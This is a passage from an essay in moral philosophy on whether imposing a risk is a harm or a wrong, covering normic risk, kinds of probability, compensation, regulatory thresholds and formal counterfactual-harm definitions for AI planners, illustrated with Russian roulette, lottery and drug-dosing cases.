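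Smith then restates the right as one against others acting in ways that make harm to a person too normal, meaning that the harm's abnormality falls below some threshold. With a suitable threshold, every version of roulette infringes this right and making toast does not.

The new measure also deals with risks that are spread over a crowd. A million tiny probabilities of harm can add up to a large one, but degrees of abnormality don't add up in this way. Whenever somebody downstream is hurt, a particular person is hurt, so the most normal situation in which anyone is hurt is also, for at least one person, the most normal situation in which they are hurt. The normic risk to a group is therefore the same as the risk to its most endangered member.

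For the chemical case, Smith has to add that the amount each person takes in varies with how they use the water, and that the highest amounts in the normal range are harmful. Nobody's illness would then need a special explanation, whether it came from the pond or the river. Everyone's normic risk is at its maximum, so using the river infringes a million rights and using the pond only one.

The table compares the three versions of the right, using Smith's threshold of one in 500,000 for high probabilities.

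| Action | Probability of harm to each person | Right against any risk | Right against high probability | Right against high normic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making toast | One in billions | Infringed | Not infringed | Not infringed |
| Roulette, one revolver | 1 in 6 | Infringed | Infringed | Infringed |
| Roulette, 100,000 revolvers | 1 in 600,000 | Infringed | Not infringed | Infringed |
| Chemical in the pond | 1 in 1,000 | Infringed | Infringed | Infringed |
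| Chemical in the river | 1 in 1,000,000 | Infringed, a million times | Not infringed | Infringed, a million times |

Bowen suggests a related idea, borrowed from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A ball at the bottom of a hole and a ball balanced on the tip of a cone may both stay where they are, but the second could easily have fallen. Bowen thinks people may have a right against others leaving their wellbeing balanced like the second ball. On his condition, Target can have a right against the game only if playing it leaves her worse off, by enough to justify a duty, in at least one situation very close to the actual one. The cylinder could easily have stopped one chamber further round, so the game meets the condition.

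The two ideas can give different verdicts on the same case. Suppose the man's toaster has a frayed wire that nobody could have known about, and it almost catches fire. The neighbour could easily have died, so Bowen's condition allows that the man infringed the neighbour's right by making toast. For Smith, a frayed wire is the kind of special factor that makes a fire abnormal. Smith's verdict seems fairer to the man, but Bowen's better reflects how close the neighbour came to dying.

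### What normic risk costs

The new measure has a drawback. In a variant of the case, a high fence runs along the river and the law punishes trespassers. People downstream can reach the water only by getting past the fence and risking a penalty, so any injury would need a special explanation. Smith makes the chemical more toxic, or adds more people, to keep the probabilities the same. There is still about a 63 per cent chance that somebody will be hurt. But each person's normic risk is now low, so pouring the chemical into the river may infringe nobody's right, while dumping it in the pond still infringes the neighbour's. On this measure, other things being equal, the man should choose the river.

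Many readers will find this hard to accept, and Smith makes little effort to persuade them. He says that anyone who thinks the river is always worse should stop trying to explain this by rights alone. They could appeal to expected harm as well. But expected harm can't replace the right, because on that measure roulette with enough revolvers is better than making toast.

Smith also mentions that people could have both rights, one against high probabilities and one against high normic risks. Suppose instead that only one neighbour lives by the fenced river, and that people in her position get through the fence so often that she has a one in six chance of being poisoned. On the normic measure alone, she might have no right against this risk, though it is as probable as the one in Roulette, but she would if people had both rights. Having both still doesn't help the million people downstream,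 since each of them faces a low probability and a low normic risk.

The case of the single neighbour also raises a doubt about the measure. If one person in six gets through the fence, it is hard to see why an injury would still need a special explanation. Smith says normality is not the same as frequency. The game with 100,000 revolvers shows that a normal outcome can be rare, but it is less clear that an abnormal one can be common. If it can't, cases of high probability and low normic risk are less of a problem for his view, but normality then depends partly on frequency.

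Smith's view may also have trouble with tiny risks. Human bodies are slightly radioactive, and a little of that radiation reaches anyone sleeping next to them. Regulators commonly assume that every dose carries some tiny risk of cancer. If so, it might seem no stranger for a particle to damage an important gene than to pass through harmlessly, since it has to go somewhere. Sleeping beside someone would then look like Russian roulette with an enormous number of chambers. Smith could answer that several other things have to go wrong before a damaged cell becomes a cancer, and that these need explaining. But if they are also matters of chance, it is difficult to say which bad luck is normal and which needs an explanation.

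It is also not obvious why people should have a right against normic risk in particular. Smith's answer, which he calls speculative, is based on responsibility. If making toast led to a fatal fire, the man would not be fully responsible, because the death would depend partly on faulty wiring or a gas leak that he didn't know about or control. If Shooter killed Target, she would be fully responsible, however many revolvers she had used. This makes normic risk less mysterious. But we might also think that Shooter is responsible because she gambled with a life for nothing, which would explain the difference without the ranking.

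Another drawback of normic risk is that it can't be calculated from a probability distribution. A gas heater might have exactly a one in 600,000 chance of killing a neighbour, and only through a rare combination of faults. It would have the same risk profile as the game with 100,000 revolvers, since both carry a 1/600,000 probability of a death and are otherwise harmless. Yet the normic risk is low for the heater and as high as possible for the game, so normic risk must depend on something that isn't in the profile.

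Whether we can recover the difference by listing outcomes in more detail depends on how we divide them up. If we list each chamber separately, the one that kills Target is as probable as any other, which might be what makes her death normal. If we list only "the gun fires" and "the gun doesn't fire", her death looks exceptional. If we divide the heater's outcomes finely enough, by the exact path of the gas or the state of each valve, every harmless outcome becomes as improbable as the fatal one. Deciding which divisions matter takes a judgement about what needs explaining. An AI system whose world model contained only risk profiles could not apply Smith's right, though one that also modelled how each outcome comes about might be able to approximate it.

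Smith thinks that probabilistic and normic risk are both legitimate ways to make the ordinary idea of risk precise, and that probabilistic risk explains why using more revolvers makes the game less bad. People who study risk have had trouble agreeing on a definition. O'Sullivan and Mace quote a 1996 address about a committee that spent four years trying to define risk, then gave up and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it clearly.

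### Why it is wrong to risk what never happens

Even if we knew exactly which risks infringe people's rights, we could still ask why it is wrong to impose a risk that never materializes. Most people would say Shooter's game was wrong because she could have killed Target, but that explanation refers to a killing that never happened.

Maheshwari (2024), in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*, distinguishes two ways to explain why imposing a risk can be wrong. Isolationist explanations point to something bad in the risk itself, such as a frustrated preference or a lost option. Unificationist explanations base the wrong of risking an act on the wrong of doing it. She thinks the two can be combined, but that the unificationist approach is closer to how people ordinarily reason. This approach also explains why risking an act is generally more wrong the more wrong the act would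 be.

Parr and Slavny defend a view of this second kind with two objections to the claims that risks are harms or that they reduce autonomy. First, if it is wrong to do something, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it, whatever makes the act wrong. If reading a friend's diary would wrong her without harming her, then tossing a coin to decide whether to read it also seems wrong, but a theory that explains wrongful risks by harm or autonomy has no particular reason to say so. Second, if earlier events fix everything that happens, Shooter's gun was never going to fire. It is then hard to find a harm or a loss of freedom in the click, but her game would still be wrong.

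According to the Buck-Passing Account, when it is wrong to risk performing an act, it is wrong because the agent raises the probability of the facts that would make the act itself wrong. Suppose Shooter risks killing Target, and killing Target would be wrong because it would deprive Target of her future and violate her right to life. Then Shooter acts wrongly because she makes it more probable that she will do those things.

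Maheshwari thinks this leaves out some of the reasons why acts are wrong. Suppose that a killer's intention is part of what makes a killing wrong. If Shooter pulls the trigger in order to kill Target, she already has that intention, not just a higher probability of having it, and it counts against her directly. If she plays for fun, she doesn't make an intention to kill more probable either. Maheshwari also suspects that the account is close to circular, because making a killing more probable is roughly what it means to risk one.

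Maheshwari's own Simple Account grounds the wrong of risking an act directly in the general moral fact that the act is wrong. Thomson had objected that if the gun doesn't fire, Shooter's wrong can't consist in harming Target, because no harming took place. Maheshwari agrees that there is no particular fact that Shooter's killing Target was wrong, because Shooter didn't kill her. But the general fact that killing is wrong holds whether or not anyone kills. It also applies if the gun, unknown to Shooter, is a fake that could never have fired.

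The Simple Account explains why an unsuccessful gamble can share in the wrongness of a killing, but not which gambles are wrong. A man making toast also risks killing someone, and the general fact that killing is wrong applies equally to him. Maheshwari can say that the benefits of everyday activities outweigh the reasons against them, as she does about driving to work. But this brings back McCarthy's difficulty with roulette and the Sunday drive, where the benefits and probabilities are equal.

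The Buck-Passing Account has the same difficulty, but it makes probability part of the explanation, so its defenders have a natural reason to say that Shooter's game is worse with one revolver than with 100,000. They could also answer the point about intentions by counting facts that already hold as well as those the agent makes more probable. With that change, the Buck-Passing Account seems the more informative of the two, although neither removes the need for something like Smith's distinction.

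### Defence, punishment and compensation without harm

If Shooter didn't harm Target, then harm can't limit the state's power, measure rights or justify defence in the way Bowen described at the outset. Harm is easiest to replace as the measure of a right. We can measure the strength of Target's right by the harm Shooter risked instead of the harm Target suffered.

The limits of the state's power are a harder question for this view, because many wrongs are none of the state's business. If A breaks a promise to B to turn a pirouette, A wrongs B, but nobody thinks A should go to prison. So a legislator can't justify a ban on Shooter's game merely by saying that it wrongs people. She also has to say that it risks killing them, and a strict follower of Mill could then accept the ban only if preventing risks counts as preventing harm.

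McCarthy bases his account of defence on rights rather than harm. He holds that force is permissible when it is necessary to stop someone from impermissibly infringing a right and is not too great for the size of the risk. You may not attack a neighbour for lighting his gas stove, because that is permissible, or a guest for being rude, because rudeness infringes no right. But the third housemate may injure Shooter to stop the game, even though the chamber is empty, and Shooter may not fight back.

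The limit on force is hard to set when the probability of harm is low. If death counts as a harm of 100, the expected harm of the game with 100,000 revolvers is 100 divided by 600,000, or about 0.00017. On McCarthy's measure, this could hardly justify pushing Shooter over. Smith is inclined to think that even extreme force could be justified, and normic risk would support his view, since the game's normic risk is at its maximum. But if normic risk alone set the limit, a rescuer could use as much force against this game as against one with a single revolver, although the single-revolver game is far more likely to kill. It seems more reasonable to let both kinds of risk affect how much force is allowed.

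McCarthy also explains how the state can punish Shooter less than a murderer without treating equally serious attempts unequally. Each attempt carries the same gamble, a mild punishment if it fails and a severe one if it succeeds, so the expected punishment is the same beforehand.

Rowe notes that if risks are not harms, we may have to give up the idea that compensation requires a harm, and McCarthy does give it up. He holds that anyone who infringes a person's right must compensate them in some way, and he describes two ways to do so. Under a rule of direct payment, someone who exposes you to a one in ten chance of losing $100 owes you $10, as long as you care only about the average outcome. Under his Natural Lottery Rule, that person owes you the full $100 if you lose it and nothing otherwise. He argues that the guarantee of full payment compensates you for the risk, because you end up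 no worse off whatever happens.

The Natural Lottery Rule looks like ordinary negligence law, in which only people who suffer an injury receive money. McCarthy gives practical reasons for preferring it. Nobody has to work out the probabilities, and for a risk of one in 10,000 it leads to 10,000 times fewer payments. He therefore thinks courts can keep turning away healthy claimants without denying that they had a right against the risk.

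Handfield and Pisciotta defend this approach partly because it makes liability depend less on luck. In Summers v. Tice, an American case from 1948, two men carelessly shot in the direction of the same person and only one hit him. They were equally careless, so it seems arbitrary to hold only one liable. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest a hybrid rule that separates what people pay from what victims receive. Suppose ten drivers each expose the other nine to a 5 per cent risk of an injury that costs $200. Each driver is liable for $90, or $10 for each person they put at risk, and anyone who is injured receives the full $200. On average there are 4.5 injuries, costing $900, which equals the drivers' total contributions.

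A guarantee of compensation if the harm occurs fails when the harm is death. Handfield and Pisciotta discuss Jones, a hospital visitor whom scientists accidentally expose to radiation, slightly raising her chance of a fatal and incurable cancer. No payment could make up for an early death, so a promise to pay if she falls ill is not worth much to her. But she might have accepted the small extra risk beforehand for a reasonable sum, and the scientists could pay her that sum now.

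Direct payment works in Jones's case because the risk is small. By the same reasoning, Shooter owes Target the amount Target would have accepted to take part in the game, even though the chamber was empty. But most people would refuse a one in six chance of death at any price.

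## Which probabilities count, and what happens when prediction improves

How much the scientists owe Jones depends on how likely the radiation was to kill her. Suppose records show that one in a thousand people who received the same dose later died of the cancer. A better test then shows that Jones's body had repaired all the damage within a day, so she was never going to fall ill. Have the scientists learned that they put her at no risk, or only that the risk did not lead to cancer?

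Which probabilities count depends on what kind of thing a probability is. Views on whether risk is itself a harm differ more deeply on this question than on desires, autonomy or dignity. A risk can lower someone's wellbeing only if the probability is a fact about that person's situation, and it is not obvious that it is.

### Frequencies and the groups people belong to

The risks that Finkelstein counts as harms are frequencies, but a frequency always belongs to some group, which philosophers call a reference class. The legal scholar Matthew Adler's *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025) gives the example of Felix, a married 60-year-old man of French ancestry who eats meat, exercises regularly and smokes. Heart attacks are much more common among men of 60 who smoke and eat meat than among people who exercise regularly. Felix belongs to both groups, so no single frequency is his risk of a heart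 attack.

Stephen Perry used this to argue against risk-harm in 2007, in a passage that Adler quotes. Perry says that only the narrowest reference class that takes account of everything causally relevant can be the correct one. For Shooter's game, we would have to narrow the class of all trigger pulls with one cartridge in six chambers to those in which the cylinder started in the same position, spun with the same force and met the same friction. If the world is deterministic, meaning that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, every pull in that class ends the same way, so the frequency of harm is either 100 per cent or 0. If it is 100 per cent, the victim suffers the injury itself and the risk adds nothing to it, and if it is 0, she was never going to be injured.

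A defender of risk-harm could pick a broader class, such as all games with one cartridge in six chambers, and get a probability of one in six. Adler thinks this would be arbitrary. An insurer might have good reasons to prefer the broader class, but those reasons would concern its business, and it is hard to see how they could make Target's life go worse.

If the world is not deterministic, the frequency in the narrowest class might lie between 0 and 100 per cent. Adler still finds it hard to see why that would make a person's life worse. The frequency isn't part of her experience, and it doesn't appear on the usual lists of things that are good for people whatever they want. It could still matter if she had a preference about it. Adler imagines two possible lives for a woman named Abby that are identical, including in her death, except that her frequency-based risk of death is higher in one.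 Abby could prefer the safer life, but Adler thinks this preference would be idiosyncratic, much as Bowen thinks people rarely want safety for its own sake.

Finkelstein's own example suggests otherwise. You fly with an airline that neglects its planes, and one of the two engines fails in midair. You find out only after leaving the plane. She thinks it plausible that the flight harmed you, compared with passengers whose planes had no such failure. Many people would agree, perhaps because they imagine the second engine failing too. Perry would answer that if the world is deterministic, the second engine was never going to fail on that flight.

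Adler accepts that if two policies differ only in that one gives somebody a higher chance of an early death, that is normally a reason to choose the other. He separates this question about how to act from whether the chance itself makes a life go better or worse. His argument covers only frequencies. He leaves open whether other kinds of objective probability could be harmful, though he suspects that the best account of them may end up close to frequencies.

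### A blank cartridge and a lottery machine

Rowe tests each kind of probability with a separate case. In the first, Adam is sitting on a park bench when Beth, unseen, aims a six-shooter at him, intending to kill him. She has loaded one cartridge, which she reasonably takes to be live, but it is a blank. Her credence that pulling the trigger will kill Adam is one in six, but he would have been unhurt even if the hammer had struck the cartridge. The risk exists only in Beth's mind. Rowe's interference objection is that such a risk can't set back Adam's interests, because a credence can't interfere with them.

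This objection is aimed at Oberdiek, whose account of risk depends on evidence and belief. He could reply that having safe options is a nonmaterial interest, so nothing needs to touch Adam to set it back. A friend who secretly betrays him also makes his life worse without affecting his body or his experiences. Rowe accepts that people have such interests, but he denies that Beth's belief affects Adam's options as a trap would. If a trapper unknowingly set a trap made of cardboard, the path would be as safe as before.

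Rowe's principle may be too broad. In a note, Stefánsson points out that Adam might have a legitimate interest in Beth loving him, and love exists only in her mind. So one person's mental state can directly affect another's interests. But Adam would care about Beth's love for its own sake, whereas her credence matters to him only if it is a guide to what the gun will do.

In the second case, Beth has a real gun. She points it at Adam and connects it to a lottery machine with 20 balls. The gun will fire immediately if the machine draws ball 13, so the probability that it kills him is 5 per cent. Rowe asks when the harm of this risk begins, which Stefánsson calls the timing objection. It can't begin when Beth sets up the machine, since there is no risk until she switches it on. Nor can it begin when the ball comes out, because Adam is then either shot or safe. So it could only begin while the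 balls are tumbling.

Rowe then adds a perfect predictor, who knows every earlier cause and foresees that ball 13 will not come up. The predictor only watches, so the machine runs as it would have anyway. A rational guardian who looks after Adam's interests and has heard the prediction would pay nothing to stop the machine, just as she would pay nothing to stop someone from pulling the trigger of a gun she knew was empty. But if the 5 per cent risk were a harm in itself, she would have a reason to pay.

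If the risk harms Adam because real people can't predict lottery balls, then the harm comes from their ignorance, and the risk again exists only in their minds.

The argument works only if the 5 per cent probability and the perfect prediction hold at the same time. Rowe says in a note that he assumes objective chances can exist in a deterministic world, and he thinks his opponents assume this too. Stefánsson replies that, on the right understanding of probability, the 5 per cent probability and the perfect prediction can't both hold.

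### The best judgement the facts allow

Stefánsson accepts that, in a deterministic world, Rowe's objections work against both credences and frequencies. He proposes a third kind of probability, from the philosopher Richard Bradley. On this account, an objective probability is the "best-possible judgement that can be made" on the facts, or the credence of an ideal reasoner who is as well informed about them as possible. No such reasoner needs to exist, because the facts alone determine what the judgement would be. This is why Stefánsson can compare risk to temperature.

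Stefánsson can therefore say that Beth harms Adam as soon as she presses the start button, provided that pressing it makes it objectively possible for ball 13 to come up. If the predictor can foresee the draw with certainty, the best possible judgement is the same as his, and the probability of ball 13 is 0. Adam then faces no risk, so the case can't show that risks are harmless. If the predictor is less than perfect, Adam may be at risk, but then the guardian may also have a reason to pay.

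The reply answers Rowe's objections as he stated them, but under it, a perfect predictor removes the risk. How much this matters depends on what "possible" means. If "possible" covers a reasoner with complete knowledge of the past and the laws of nature, then every probability in a deterministic world is 0 or 1, and no one there suffers a pure risk. That is nearly Perry's conclusion. Stefánsson says his account allows for harmful pure risks even in a deterministic world, so he must mean something narrower by "possible".

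He might mean what people could find out with the instruments they have. But then if engineers in another country built a computer that could predict lottery balls, Adam's risk would fall to 0 although nothing near his bench had changed. Temperature doesn't change for that kind of reason. It is better to let physics set the limit, so that the ideal reasoner knows whatever any physical device could measure and compute. This keeps the probability independent of minds and technology, but how much risk Beth imposed would depend on how precisely a device could track 20 tumbling balls.

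Shooter's game is a harder case for Stefánsson than the lottery machine, because anyone who looked could see where the cartridge had stopped. If the ideal reasoner knows this, Target was at risk only while the cylinder was spinning, which might have been before Shooter came into the room. To conclude that the risk is one in six when Shooter pulls the trigger, Stefánsson would have to exclude the cartridge's position from the relevant facts. Defenders of Finkelstein faced the same difficulty when they had to say how much a well-informed Target would know.

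A related dispute concerns Duncan Pritchard's modal account of risk. On this account, a risk is higher the more similar the actual world is to the nearest possible world in which the harm happens. Ebert, Smith and Durbach objected in 2020 with the case of someone about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia. If there is asbestos in the wall, the harm happens in the actual world, so the risk is as high as it can be. If there isn't, the risk is lower. The person drilling therefore can't judge the risk without first judging whether there is asbestos, which they don't know. *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023) defends this objection against Pritchard's answer and also discusses whether risk is objective or varies from one perspective to another.

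Stefánsson's ideal reasoner would presumably know what was in the wall, so the same complaint applies to his view. Rowe similarly argues at the end of his paper that even if someone identified an interest that an objective risk sets back, people usually couldn't tell whether they were imposing such a risk or how large it was.

### What a reasonable person would believe

Oberdiek's alternative starts from what people can know. According to Kenneth Simons's Jotwell review, Oberdiek thinks a person's own credence is too lenient a standard, because it excuses someone who ignores evidence of danger and sincerely believes an action is safe. Oberdiek also thinks frequencies are too indefinite to guide anyone, because they vary with the reference class we choose. Simons gives the example of an employee who pushes a passenger onto a subway train. An injury to somebody far along the platform seems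 extremely improbable, but it is easy to foresee if we describe the passenger as a person carrying dynamite.

Oberdiek therefore measures a risk by the evidence that a reasonable person would have after taking reasonable care to find out the facts. If several descriptions of the risk fit, he requires the gravest. A mine owner in West Virginia must consider the danger to coal miners, not the lower average danger to everyone in coal country. Simons thinks this is a sensible middle course but doubts that the rule about descriptions settles much. Miners who are inattentive, who are already ill, or who choose not to use safety equipment face more danger than other miners, and the rule doesn't determine which group counts. He also thinks the rule may be too strict where people impose similar risks on one another and share the benefits, as drivers do.

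On Oberdiek's standard, Beth imposed a one in six risk when she fired the blank, since a reasonable person in her position would have thought the cartridge was live. The lottery machine carries a 5 per cent risk unless Beth could have consulted the predictor, as a reasonable person would have done. These seem the right probabilities for judging whether Beth wronged Adam, but they are less convincing for judging whether she harmed him. If the shop sold her a blank by mistake, her evidence was misleading, and it is odd to say that a misleading label on a box of ammunition made Adam worse off.

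### How a 5 per cent risk changes under better prediction

Rowe and Stefánsson discuss a perfect predictor and, briefly, an imperfect one, but neither works out how the size of a risk-harm changes as prediction gradually improves. The calculation is simple and relevant to both of their positions.

Suppose Beth runs her machine on a thousand people, one at a time, and the gun kills 50 of them, which is the average number. Death counts as a harm of 100. The first predictor uses only the fact that there are 20 balls, so it gives every person a 5 per cent risk. The second tracks the balls as they start to move and sorts the people into two groups. It gives 200 people a 20 per cent risk, and 40 of them die. It gives the other 800 a 1.25 per cent risk, and 10 of them die. The third predictor is perfect, so it gives 50 people a probability of 1 and the other 950 a probability of 0.

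The average is 5 per cent each time. This follows from a general rule of probability. If we average the probabilities a predictor might reach after learning more, weighting each by how likely the predictor is to reach it, we get the probability it started with. For the average to also match the actual share of deaths, the predictor must be well calibrated, meaning, for example, that deaths follow in 20 per cent of the cases it rates at 20 per cent.

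Suppose risk-harm is proportional to probability, as in Bowen's crude rule, so a 5 per cent risk of death is a harm of 5.

| | Knows only the number of balls | Watches the balls start to move | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of death | 5% for all 1,000 | 20% for 200, 1.25% for 800 | 100% for 50, 0 for 950 |
| Total risk-harm | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Risk-harm to the 950 survivors | 4,750 | 4,187.5 | 0 |
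| People above a 10% limit | 0 | 200 | 50 |
| People above a 3% limit | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |

The total risk-harm never changes, but better prediction moves it from the survivors to the people who die. With perfect prediction, the 50 victims have a risk-harm of 100 each and nobody else has any, so each person's risk-harm equals their outcome harm. If the injury absorbs the risk-harm, as Finkelstein holds, her theory and the outcome-only view then agree on how much each person is harmed.

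Pure risk-harm is the risk-harm that falls on survivors. A person whose probability of death is *p* has a risk-harm of 100 × *p* and a 1 − *p* chance of surviving to bear it, so the average pure risk-harm is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). The quantity *p* × (1 − *p*) is also the variance of a yes-or-no event, a standard measure of how uncertain its outcome is. On the proportional rule, the pure risk-harm in the world is therefore the remaining uncertainty multiplied by the size of the harm.

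This is awkward for anyone who measures risk-harm by credences. With absorption, the total harm from Beth's machine is 9,750 for the first predictor (4,750 to the survivors and 5,000 to the dead) and 5,000 for the perfect one. But the same 50 people die in both cases, and the predictor could run in a sealed room without anyone learning its results. It is hard to believe that running a better predictor could nearly halve the harm Beth did. Stefánsson avoids this result because he counts only the best possible prediction, whether or not anyone makes it. But the better that prediction is, the less pure risk-harm there is on his view.

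With a threshold, by contrast, the number of people who have a complaint changes as the predictor learns more. If people have a complaint only when their risk exceeds 10 per cent, nobody has one at the first level of knowledge, 200 people do at the second and 50 do at the third. With a limit of 3 per cent, the number falls from 1,000 to 200 and then to 50. So using the same machine can break the rule or comply with it depending on who is predicting, and more knowledge can change the verdict in either direction. Someone who had to keep every person's risk under 10 per cent would also have a reason not to watch the balls.

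Real limits have the same feature. Adler (2007), *Why De Minimis?*, describes several that American regulators use. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency must consider stricter emission standards for an industry if a pollutant adds more than one in a million to the lifetime cancer risk of the most exposed person. Adler classes such tests as tests of frequencies. A pollutant that added exactly one in a million to the risk of each of a million people would pass, and we should expect it to cause one extra cancer. If a genetic test then showed that all the danger fell on a thousand of them, each of those people would face an added risk of one in a thousand, a thousand times the limit, though we should still expect one extra cancer.

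Adler argues that such cut-offs have no basis in ideal moral theory, which sets out rules for perfectly rational people who follow them. The cut-offs might still be useful shortcuts for officials with limited time, but in his view nobody has a good method for telling which ones are justified. In *Against 'Individual Risk'*, he argues that regulators should understand risk as a matter of credences instead of frequencies, and should consider risks to the population as well as to individuals.

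### Chance that no predictor can remove

Suppose Beth replaces the lottery balls with a radioactive sample and a detector. The gun fires if the detector clicks within a minute, which has a probability of 5 per cent. On the usual understanding of quantum physics, nobody could predict the click more accurately by learning more about the sample. Perry's narrowest reference class would then have a frequency of 5 per cent, and Rowe's perfect predictor could not exist. Stefánsson remarks that the argument from the predictor may make little sense for such processes.

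Here a defender of risk-harm can appeal to an objective probability, a feature of the situation that better prediction will not remove. Across a thousand runs, the survivors' share of the risk-harm would stay at about 4,750 however much prediction improved.

But this shows only that the risk is real. It doesn't answer Adler's doubt about why the risk should count as a loss. The guardian can't settle that by paying to switch off the detector beforehand, since she would do so simply to prevent Adam's death. We need to ask her afterwards, when the minute has passed without a click. Suppose she could choose, for Adam's sake, between a past in which the detector ran and didn't click and one in which Beth never switched it on, with everything else in his life the same, as in Abby's two lives. If the risk was a harm, she should prefer the second past. She may well prefer that Beth had behaved better,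 but it is hard to name anything Adam would gain. Someone who still thinks he would be better off in the second past contradicts no fact of physics, so the disagreement at this point is about value.

Restricting risk-harm to irreducible chance would also have odd results in ordinary cases. We don't know how much of the uncertainty about a spinning cylinder or a tired driver comes from quantum events and how much from ignorance of small physical details. If only the quantum part could harm, whether Shooter harmed Target would depend on the physics of revolvers. Two games that felt the same to Shooter and seemed equally dangerous to everyone might then differ in whether they harmed anybody.

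### When the victim, the imposer and an AI system disagree

Credences differ from person to person, so a risk measured by credences has no single size. Adler thinks credences can still make a life go worse in two ways, which explains how he can reject frequency-based risk-harm and still appear on Bowen's list of people who defend risk-harm. One is fear. He thinks it is worse to feel dread and believe that one may die than to have the unpleasant feeling alone, though this can't happen in a case of pure risk. The other is disrespect, as when someone secretly plays Russian roulette on a person he despises, and there the player's belief is the one that matters.

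An act can still be disrespectful when its outcome is perfectly predicted. Placani writes that the victim's interest in dignity is set back "even if it is somehow known that the bullet will miss". But Rowe concludes from his case of the blank, as the example of the secretly emptied revolver also suggested, that any harm would then lie in the insult and not in the risk.

An AI system adds another set of credences, and the system may itself be imposing the risk. Suppose a self-driving car passes close to a cyclist and nobody is injured. The car's software estimated the probability of a collision at one in ten million. The cyclist, hearing the car behind her, thought she had a one in ten chance of being hit. An engineer later finds a fault in a sensor and concludes that, on the evidence the company should have had, the probability was one in a thousand.

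The cyclist's probability explains her fear, and that fear is an outcome harm even if the software was right. Under Oberdiek's standard, we would use the engineer's probability to decide whether the company wronged her. The software's probability determined how the car drove. If the cyclist had been wearing headphones and noticed nothing, she would have felt no fear, but the engineer's and the software's probabilities would have been the same.

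None of the three is an obvious measure of a harm she suffered merely from being at risk. The software's own number would be a particularly bad one, because the system could lower the measured harm by becoming overconfident. Its developers could detect the overconfidence by comparing its predictions with how often collisions follow, but directly checking a probability as small as one in ten million would require records of tens of millions of similar passes.

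## How a probabilistic planner would score a risky action

The self-driving car's software had to choose a path before anyone knew whether it would hit the cyclist. A planner like this needs a rule that turns each action's risk profile into a single score. Computer scientists have written formal definitions of harm for such rules. The two best-developed definitions first specify how much an outcome harms somebody and then factor in the probabilities, so neither treats a risk as a harm in itself.

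### Comparing an outcome with a default action

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) begins with two drugs for a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. The mild drug cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die of the disease. The strong drug cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Eighty per cent of patients survive on either drug, so a planner that looks only at survival would score them equally. Doctors prefer the mild drug because it kills no one who would have lived untreated.

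To capture this preference, they turn the counterfactual account of harm into a formula. The formula requires a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that determine each patient's outcome under every possible action from certain background facts about the patient. In the example, half of the patients would recover on their own, 40 per cent resist the mild drug, and 20 per cent are allergic to the strong one. These facts are independent of one another, and their frequencies are the only probabilities in the model.

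The harm that action *a* did to a person who ended up with outcome *y* is then:

harm(a, y) = sum over y′ of P(y′ under the default action, given a and y) × max(0, U(y′) − U(y))

Here *y′* is an outcome the person might have had if the agent had taken some default action instead, and *U* is how good an outcome is for that person. The "max" discards the cases in which they would have been no better off. To forecast harm before acting, the planner averages over the outcomes that might follow:

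expected harm(a) = sum over y of P(y given a) × harm(a, y)

Suppose survival scores 1, death scores 0, and the default is to give no treatment. A patient who died on the strong drug had a 0.5 probability of recovering without it, so the harm to that patient is 0.5. Since 20 per cent of patients die on this drug, its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. Everyone who dies on the mild drug would have died anyway, so its expected harm is 0.

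The 0.5 that remains after the patient has died measures our doubt about what would have happened without the drug, not the danger he was in. Lord Nicholls wanted to award Malcolm Gregg a proportion of full damages because of the same kind of doubt.

For Roulette, the natural default is that Shooter stays in her own room. The harm is then 0 if the chamber is empty, and the expected harm is 15, as in the risk profile given earlier. A designer could still add risk-harm by hand, because Richens and his co-authors let *U* depend on the action as well as the outcome. If the designer assigned a score of −2 to a night on which someone aimed a revolver at Target, the formula would give a harm of 2. But the designer would have to choose that score first, and the formula provides no reason to do so.

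They also define expected benefit, by reversing the subtraction in the first formula, and prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its gain in expected utility over the default. The strong drug has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, and the mild drug has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, so both gain 0.3. A planner that maximises expected utility therefore gives a death it causes the same weight as a death it prevents. To change this, Richens and colleagues subtract an extra penalty:

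score(a) = expected utility(a) − λ × expected harm(a)

The number λ (lambda) is the planner's harm aversion. With λ at 1, the mild drug scores 0.8 and the strong drug 0.7.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary risk aversion, as another of their examples shows. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. An assistant that penalises variance does not make the trade at any level of risk aversion. It shrinks or cancels the investment instead, because it treats the market's fluctuations as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm makes the trade if λ is above about 12 and multiplies the investment by 20 if λ is lower.

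The default action can be something other than doing nothing. If clinical guidelines call for the mild drug, but a doctor gives nothing and the patient dies, it makes sense to compare the death with what the mild drug would have done, and the doctor may have harmed the patient. For a passer-by with no duty to treat anyone, the default is not to treat, so doing nothing harms nobody. The formula doesn't specify the default, so whoever builds the planner has to choose it. If they choose inaction, the planner can never score its own inaction as harmful.

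### Choosing a dose

Richens and his co-authors tested their score on a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Other researchers had fitted the model to a meta-analysis of randomised trials in patients with schizoaffective disorder. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve, in points on a standard scale, at each daily dose. The default was a dose of zero, so a patient counted as harmed if he did worse on the drug than he would have without it. The team calculated the best dose for λ values of 0, 10 and 100.

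The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with λ at 0 and 17.3 mg with λ at 100. Giving up 0.2 per cent of the average improvement halved the expected harm, and giving up 2 per cent reduced it by 90 per cent.

These percentages describe a very small expected harm, which we can calculate from the parameters in the paper's appendix. At 19.3 mg, the average improvement is about 10.4 points and the expected harm is only about 0.005 points, because the model implies that about one patient in 240 does worse than on no drug. The 90 per cent reduction lowers the expected harm to about 0.0005 points. Because the expected harm is so small to begin with, λ has to be as high as 100 to change the dose by 2 mg.

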